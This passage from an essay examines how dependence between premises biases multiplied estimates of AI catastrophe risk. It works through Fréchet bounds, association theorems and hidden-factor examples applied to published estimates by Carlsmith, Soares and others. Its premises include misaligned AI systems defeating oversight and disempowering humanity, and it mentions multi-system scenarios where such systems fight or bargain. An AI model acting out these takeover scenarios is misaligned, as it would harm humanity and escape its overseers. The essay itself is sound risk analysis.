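Dung thought the main route they had neglected was a world with many superintelligent systems, in which aligned ones restrain misaligned ones. Cappelen and colleagues offered a simple model of this route. If each system has the same chance of being aligned, the outcome in a world with one system depends entirely on whether that system is aligned, while a world with many will contain some aligned systems that can bargain for a share of resources on humanity's behalf. They listed several reasons for doubt, including that the systems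 might fight instead of bargaining.

The model also assumes that whether one system is aligned is independent of whether the others are. If companies train their systems with the same few methods, most could be misaligned for the same reason, and having many systems would offer little more protection than having one. Dung and Mai's comparison makes that possibility hard to dismiss.

### Comparing the estimates

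Positive links are stronger than negative ones in most of these estimates, largely because later steps to catastrophe are hard to reach without the earlier ones. The strongest negative links come from visible failures that lead to bans, shutdowns and regulation. These links could lower a scorer's probability for a later step from 40 percent to 25, but they seldom make the step less likely than it would have been if the earlier steps were false. The 2.6 percent estimate by Bentham's Bulldog, which depends on a near-miss leading to a shutdown, gives negative links more weight than the other estimates do.

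The table gives the likely direction of the error if the scorer has updated too little on the earlier items. It omits errors from routes the author did not list, except where they run in the opposite direction to the error from updating too little.

| Estimate | What the author combines | Main positive links | Main negative links | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith: 5% risk by 2070 | Six steps to catastrophe | Incentives and difficult alignment lead to damage, and the same difficulty hampers defence | Warning shots and large losses prompt caution | Too low, though the step to disempowerment could be too high |
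| Bentham's Bulldog: 2.6% risk | Five chances that prevention fails | Failure of ordinary training casts doubt on better methods | A near-miss leads to a shutdown | Too low |
| Soares: over 90% risk | Sixteen conditions for survival, without separate scores | General competence helps with all of them | None discussed | Too high if a reader multiplies the conditions |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders: 0.4% chance of arrival by 2043 | Ten steps to cheap, general AI | Technical progress makes later technical steps easier | Regulation and war become more likely | Too low for arrival |
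| Dung and Mai: no total | Seven safety methods and their weaknesses | Cheap methods fail under the same conditions | None discussed | Too low if a reader multiplies the failure rates |
| Cappelen and colleagues: 6.25% risk with even odds for each safeguard | Four safeguards that must all fail | Alignment and oversight have overlapping difficulties | Accidents make a ban more likely | Unclear, since shared difficulties make it too low and missing survival routes make it too high |

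## How large the error could be

If an estimate is probably too low, the right figure could be slightly higher or many times higher. The probabilities of the separate premises limit how large the error can be, and even rough knowledge of how the premises are connected narrows the range considerably.

### The range that marginal probabilities allow

The error is largest when a scorer ignores the earlier premises completely, so that each supposedly conditional score is really a marginal probability. Carlsmith did not do this, but treating his scores as marginal shows how far off the total could be in the worst case.

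The limits for this case are the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. For premises with marginal probabilities p₁ to pₙ, they are:

$$\max(0,\ p_1 + \cdots + p_n - (n-1)) \ \le\ P(\text{all true}) \ \le\ \min(p_1, \ldots, p_n)$$

*Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) traces the lower limit to work Fréchet published in 1935. The upper limit holds because the premises can't all be true more often than the least likely of them is. The lower limit comes from counting the futures in which a premise is false. If one premise is false in 15 of 100 futures, another in 10 and a third in 5, then at most 30 futures contain a false premise, and all three premises are true in at least 70.

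Read this way, Carlsmith's six premises have a 35, 20, 60, 35, 60 and 5 percent chance of being false. These add up to 215 percent, so at least one premise could be false in every future, and the lower limit on the probability that all six are true is zero. The upper limit is 40 percent, the probability he gives to each of his two least likely premises, alignment difficulty and disempowerment. The table gives the same calculation for other estimates.

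| Estimate | Product | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, six premises | 5.1% | 0% | 40% |
| Carlsmith, three premises | 4.6% | 0% | 20% |
| Bentham's Bulldog, five stages | 2.6% | 0% | 30% |
| Superforecasters' medians, May 2023 | 0.2% | 0% | 5% |
| Lifland, six premises | 30% | 0% | 65% |
| Soares, six premises | 69% | 65% | 85% |

Neither end of Carlsmith's range is plausible. The total reaches 40 percent only if alignment is hard in exactly the same forty futures in which AI disempowers humanity, and every other premise holds in all forty. The total is zero if AI disempowers humanity only in futures where alignment is easy.

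The upper limit also applies if the scorer only partly conditioned. If the premises are positively dependent, a score between the conditional and marginal probabilities is still no lower than the marginal one. The lowest score on the list is therefore still an upper limit on the total, however little the scorer conditioned.

Soares's range is narrow because his premises fail in so few futures that it matters little whether the failures overlap.

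### When the product is a guaranteed minimum

A scorer usually knows more than the premises' marginal probabilities. If the premises tend to come true together, we would expect the product of those probabilities to be too low. Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966) found a condition under which the product can never be too high. In *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, they wanted a lower limit on the reliability of machines whose parts can break down and return to service.

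Write 1 for a premise that is true and 0 for one that is false. Now take any tally of the premises that can only stay the same or rise when another premise becomes true, such as "at least three of the six are true". Premises are associated if no two of these tallies are negatively correlated. In symbols, for all such tallies F and G of the premises X,

$$\text{Cov}[F(X), G(X)] \ge 0$$

The guarantee follows in a few steps. Let F record whether A₁ is true, and let G record whether all the other premises are true. Association then gives

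$$P(A_1 \text{ and} \ldots \text{and } A_n) \ \ge\ P(A_1) \times P(A_2 \text{ and} \ldots \text{and } A_n)$$

Any subset of associated premises is also associated, so we can split off A₂, then A₃, and so on in the same way. The probability that all the premises are true is therefore at least the naive product.

*Association of Random Variables, with Applications*, the journal article that followed in 1967, confirmed that it is enough to check tallies that take only the values 0 and 1. Six premises still allow more than seven million of these, too many to check one by one. It is easier to think about causes, because Esary and colleagues proved that independent quantities are always associated, and that quantities that only rise with associated quantities are associated too.

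Suppose the premises depend on background facts, such as how hard it is to understand AI systems and how poorly governments cooperate, along with chance events that each affect one premise. If these facts and events are independent of one another, and no fact makes one premise more likely and another less likely, the premises are associated and the naive product is a lower bound on the probability that all of them are true. The two rival views of AI in the earlier example meet this condition, because one of the views makes every premise more likely.

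The condition fails if a fact makes alignment harder but also makes companies more careful. The product may still be too low in that case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Esary and colleagues observed that their limit was a very good approximation when the parts of a machine were fairly reliable. For example, a machine that needs two of its three parts fails if any pair of parts fails. If each part works 90 percent of the time, multiplying the chances that each pair has at least one working part gives 97.0 percent, and the true reliability is 97.2 percent. If each part works 40 percent of the time, the product is 26 percent and the true figure is 35 percent. As with Soares's scores, dependence matters little when each part is likely to work.

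They also noted that the limit is conservative, which engineers usually want. A lower bound on the chance that a machine works errs on the side of caution, but a lower bound on the chance of an AI catastrophe can understate the risk.

*Negative Association of Random Variables with Applications* (Joag-Dev and Proschan, 1983) later defined the negative counterpart. Quantities are negatively associated if, for any two groups of them with no member in common, no increasing function of one group is positively correlated with an increasing function of the other. If the premises are negatively associated, the probability that all of them are true is at most the naive product. The groups have to be separate because every increasing function is positively correlated with itself, as *Hyperbolicity and stable polynomials in combinatorics and probability* (2012) explains, so reversing the sign in the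 earlier definition would not work.

Suppose a bag holds three red balls and three blue ones, and three are drawn without putting any back. The chance that all three are red is 5 percent, but multiplying three even chances, as if the draws were independent, gives 12.5 percent. Multiplying the premises of an AI risk argument would overestimate the risk in the same way if each failure used up some of a limited resource that the next failure needed, such as the public's willingness to tolerate dangerous products.

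### Why checking pairs is not enough

If an argument has two premises and they are positively linked, multiplying their probabilities gives an estimate that is too low. Esary and colleagues showed that two yes-or-no events are associated whenever they are not negatively correlated. With three premises, the product can be too high even if every pair is positively linked, so judging dependence two premises at a time, as people usually do, can be misleading.

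Suppose that in ten of a hundred possible futures, alignment is hard and companies deploy carelessly. In another ten, alignment is hard and governments are weak, and in ten more, companies are careless and governments are weak. In the remaining seventy, none of the three conditions holds. Each condition holds in 20 futures, but if one holds, each of the others has a 50 percent chance of holding too. Every pair is strongly positively linked, yet the three conditions never all hold at once, perhaps because any two problems together frighten people enough to prevent the third.

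Multiplying the probabilities as if the premises were independent gives 0.8 percent in this example, but the true probability is zero, because the last premise has zero probability when both of the others hold. Conditioning each premise only on the one just before it gives a worse estimate of 5 percent (20 percent times 50 percent times 50 percent).

Something similar can happen even if every pair is exactly independent. Two fair coin tosses give an example with three events: the first coin lands heads, the second lands heads, and the coins differ. Knowing that one of these events happened doesn't change the chance of either of the others. But if both coins land heads, they can't differ, so the three events never happen together.

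Ramachandra and Natarajan worked out the lowest possible probability that n events all happen when every pair of them is independent. If p₁ is the smallest of the marginal probabilities, the limit is

$$\max\left(0,\ p_1\,(p_2 + \cdots + p_n - (n-2))\right)$$

Someone who had checked all fifteen pairs of Carlsmith's premises and found each pair independent could conclude only that the total lies between 0 and 16 percent. The lowest possible total is still zero because the five scores other than the smallest add up to 3.45, which is less than 4. The highest is at most 16 percent because alignment difficulty and disempowerment, each scored at 40 percent, would both be true in 40 percent of 40 percent of futures. For Soares's scores, the same knowledge raises the lower limit from 65 to 68 percent.

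### Why six premises cannot all strongly oppose one another

Two events can be perfect opposites, so that one happens exactly when the other doesn't, but six events can't all be opposites of one another. For example, if hard alignment makes careless deployment unlikely, and careless deployment makes strong regulation unlikely, then hard alignment and strong regulation will tend to occur together.

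The limit on a shared correlation is easy to derive. Rescale each of the six premises so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and let r be the correlation between every pair. The variance of the sum is six variances plus thirty correlations, and no variance can be negative:

$$6 + 30r \ge 0, \quad \text{so} \quad r \ge -0.2$$

Three premises can't all have pairwise correlations below −0.5, and this limit gets closer to zero as premises are added. Positive correlation has no such limit, since all six premises could be true in exactly the same futures.

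Even a weak negative correlation, such as −0.2 between each pair of premises, can make it impossible for all of them to be true. If exactly three of six premises must be true, and each set of three is equally likely, then each premise has a 50 percent chance of being true and every pair has a correlation of −0.2. Multiplying the six probabilities gives 1.6 percent, but the true probability that all six hold is zero, so the estimate is 1.6 points too high. If each premise still had a 50 percent chance but all six were always true or false together, the true probability would be 50 percent, and the same estimate would be about 48 points too low.

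### A moderate case

Real dependence probably lies well inside these extremes. Suppose a single hidden factor, such as how often AI systems fail in unforeseen ways, affects three of Carlsmith's premises: alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment. Suppose also that this factor is equally likely to be high or low. If it is high, each of the three premises is 20 percentage points more likely than his score. If it is low, each is 20 points less likely, so each premise's average probability still equals his score.

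If the factor is high, the three premises have probabilities of 60, 85 and 60 percent, which multiply to 30.6 percent. If it is low, they have probabilities of 20, 45 and 20 percent, which multiply to 1.8 percent. The average of the two products is 16.2 percent. Multiplying this by his probabilities for feasibility, incentives and existential catastrophe gives 8.0 percent, compared with 5.1 percent if the three premises are independent.

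The factor could also push the premises in different directions. If it makes companies hold back, high-impact failures might be 20 points less likely when the factor is high, while the other two premises are more likely. The total is then 4.8 percent. If it also alarms governments enough to make disempowerment less likely, the total is 3.9 percent. The table shows these three cases for larger and smaller shifts.

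| Size of the shift | All three premises move together | High-impact failures move the opposite way | High-impact failures and disempowerment both move the opposite way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 5.9% | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| 20 points | 8.0% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| 30 points | 11.6% | 4.5% | 2.2% |

A formula explains the pattern. Let a, b and c be the average probabilities of the three premises and d the size of the shift. The probability that all three are true is

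$$abc + d^2\,(s_{ab}\,c + s_{ac}\,b + s_{bc}\,a)$$

where each s is +1 if the factor moves that pair the same way and −1 if it moves them in opposite ways. All three signs can be positive, but at most two can be negative, since two premises that both oppose another must agree with each other. This is why the first column of totals moves further from 5.1 percent than the others. The shift enters as a square, so doubling it from 10 to 20 points makes the error four times as large.

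These figures still treat Carlsmith's scores as averages over the hidden factor, which is correct only if he did not condition on the earlier premises. If all three premises move together, supposing that alignment is hard raises the probability of a high factor from 50 to 75 percent. Someone who conditioned fully would then put high-impact failures at 75 percent instead of 65 and disempowerment at 54 percent instead of 40, for a total of 8.0 percent. Someone who made only half of that adjustment would put them at 70 and 47 percent, for a total of 6.5 percent.

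The 2.6 percent estimate by Bentham's Bulldog changes in a similar way. If one factor shifts the failure chances of ordinary training, better methods and a shutdown up or down together by 20 points, his total rises to 5.5 percent. If trouble with alignment instead makes a shutdown more likely, so that the shutdown's failure chance moves opposite to the other two, the total falls to 2.0 percent.

### How small errors compound

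By the chain rule, the ratio between the true probability and the naive product is the product of the adjustments that a scorer should have made to each premise:

$$\frac{P(\text{all true})}{\text{naive product}} = \frac{P(A_2 \mid A_1)}{P(A_2)} \times \frac{P(A_3 \mid A_1, A_2)}{P(A_3)} \times \cdots \times \frac{P(A_n \mid A_1, \ldots, A_{n-1})}{P(A_n)}$$

In the moderate case, raising the probability of high-impact failures from 65 to 75 percent multiplies the total by 1.15, and raising the probability of disempowerment from 40 to 54 percent multiplies it by 1.35. Together, the two changes multiply the total by 1.56.

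The error grows quickly as more scores need adjusting. In a list of six premises, a scorer can under-condition five, since nothing comes before the first. If each of those five scores should be a tenth higher, the correct product is about 1.6 times the estimate. If each should be a fifth higher, for example 48 percent instead of 40, the correct product is about 2.5 times the estimate.

Carlsmith's estimate can't increase that much, because his 95 percent for existential catastrophe can't rise by a fifth. Raising only the other four scores by a fifth would put strong incentives at 96 percent, alignment difficulty at 48, high-impact failures at 78 and disempowerment at 48. The product would be 10.7 percent, about double his figure, though no score would move by more than 16 points.

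Errors compound like this only if they are in the same direction. A scorer who made two scores a fifth too low and two a fifth too high would get close to the right overall probability. When premises are positively dependent, under-conditioning lowers every score it affects, so the errors don't cancel.

Sampling from ranges has the same problem. Suppose Carlsmith was unsure whether three of his scores should be 20 points higher or lower. Drawing each score separately gives an average total of 5.1 percent, while drawing all three high or all three low together gives 8.0 percent. Separate draws also rarely produce several high scores at once, which is one reason sampling can make a range look too narrow. Carlsmith found that sampling narrowed his own range a little.

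Bates conceded that correlation between premises was the biggest limitation of the essay that put the risk at 1.6 percent. That figure came from multiplying scores from different survey respondents. Multiplying each respondent's own six scores raised the geometric mean from 1.6 to 2.3 percent and the ordinary average from 9.6 to 17.3 percent. The geometric mean gives low estimates more weight than an ordinary average does. Bates thought the independence assumption might be lowering the result by about half, and considered this acceptable because the estimates differed by several orders of magnitude anyway.

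### Points, ratios and the scores themselves

In Carlsmith's own sensitivity tests, his total ranged from 1 percent or less to about 40 percent. With a moderate hidden factor, it ranged only from 3.9 to 8.0 percent. For his estimate, then, disagreement about how likely each premise is matters more than moderate dependence between them.

The top of his range happens to match the upper Fréchet limit, but the two figures rest on different assumptions. Six scores have to average about 86 percent to multiply to 40 percent, so his high total requires nearly every premise to be likely. The Fréchet limit is calculated from his original scores, supposing that the premises are true together as often as those scores allow.

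If the naive product is 5.1 percent, the true figure can be at most 5.1 percentage points lower, but it can be nearly 35 points higher. As a ratio, the error can be large in both directions, because the true figure can be up to 7.8 times the product, a hundredth of it, or zero. Carlsmith remarked that variation towards higher risk might be especially worrying.

The right measure depends on the decision. A government weighing the expected harm of a catastrophe against the cost of preventing it needs to know how many points the estimate is off by, and the larger errors in points are all underestimates. A small overestimate might mislead a funder who wants to know whether AI is a bigger danger than another threat with a 3 percent chance of catastrophe. If the true figure for AI were 2.2 percent, as in the last row of the earlier table, the funder would rank the two dangers in the wrong order.

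When an argument lists conditions that must all be met for safety, assuming independence can overstate the risk by much more than it can understate it. In the earlier example, each of the sixteen conditions had a 64 percent chance of being met, and treating them as independent put the risk of ruin at 99.9 percent. The upper Fréchet limit on survival is 64 percent, so the risk could be as low as 36 percent with the same separate chances.

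The same applies when one failure among many is enough. If each of the ten developers from earlier is 10 percent likely to release a dangerous system, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one release is 65 percent. If the same developments would lead all ten to release one, the chance could be as low as 10 percent. If no two of them would ever do so in the same future, it would be 100 percent. Even if every pair of developers were known to be independent, the maximum would still be 91 percent. Ramachandra and Natarajan proved that, for any number of events with any probabilities, pairwise independence never lowers the maximum chance of at least one event by more than a quarter.
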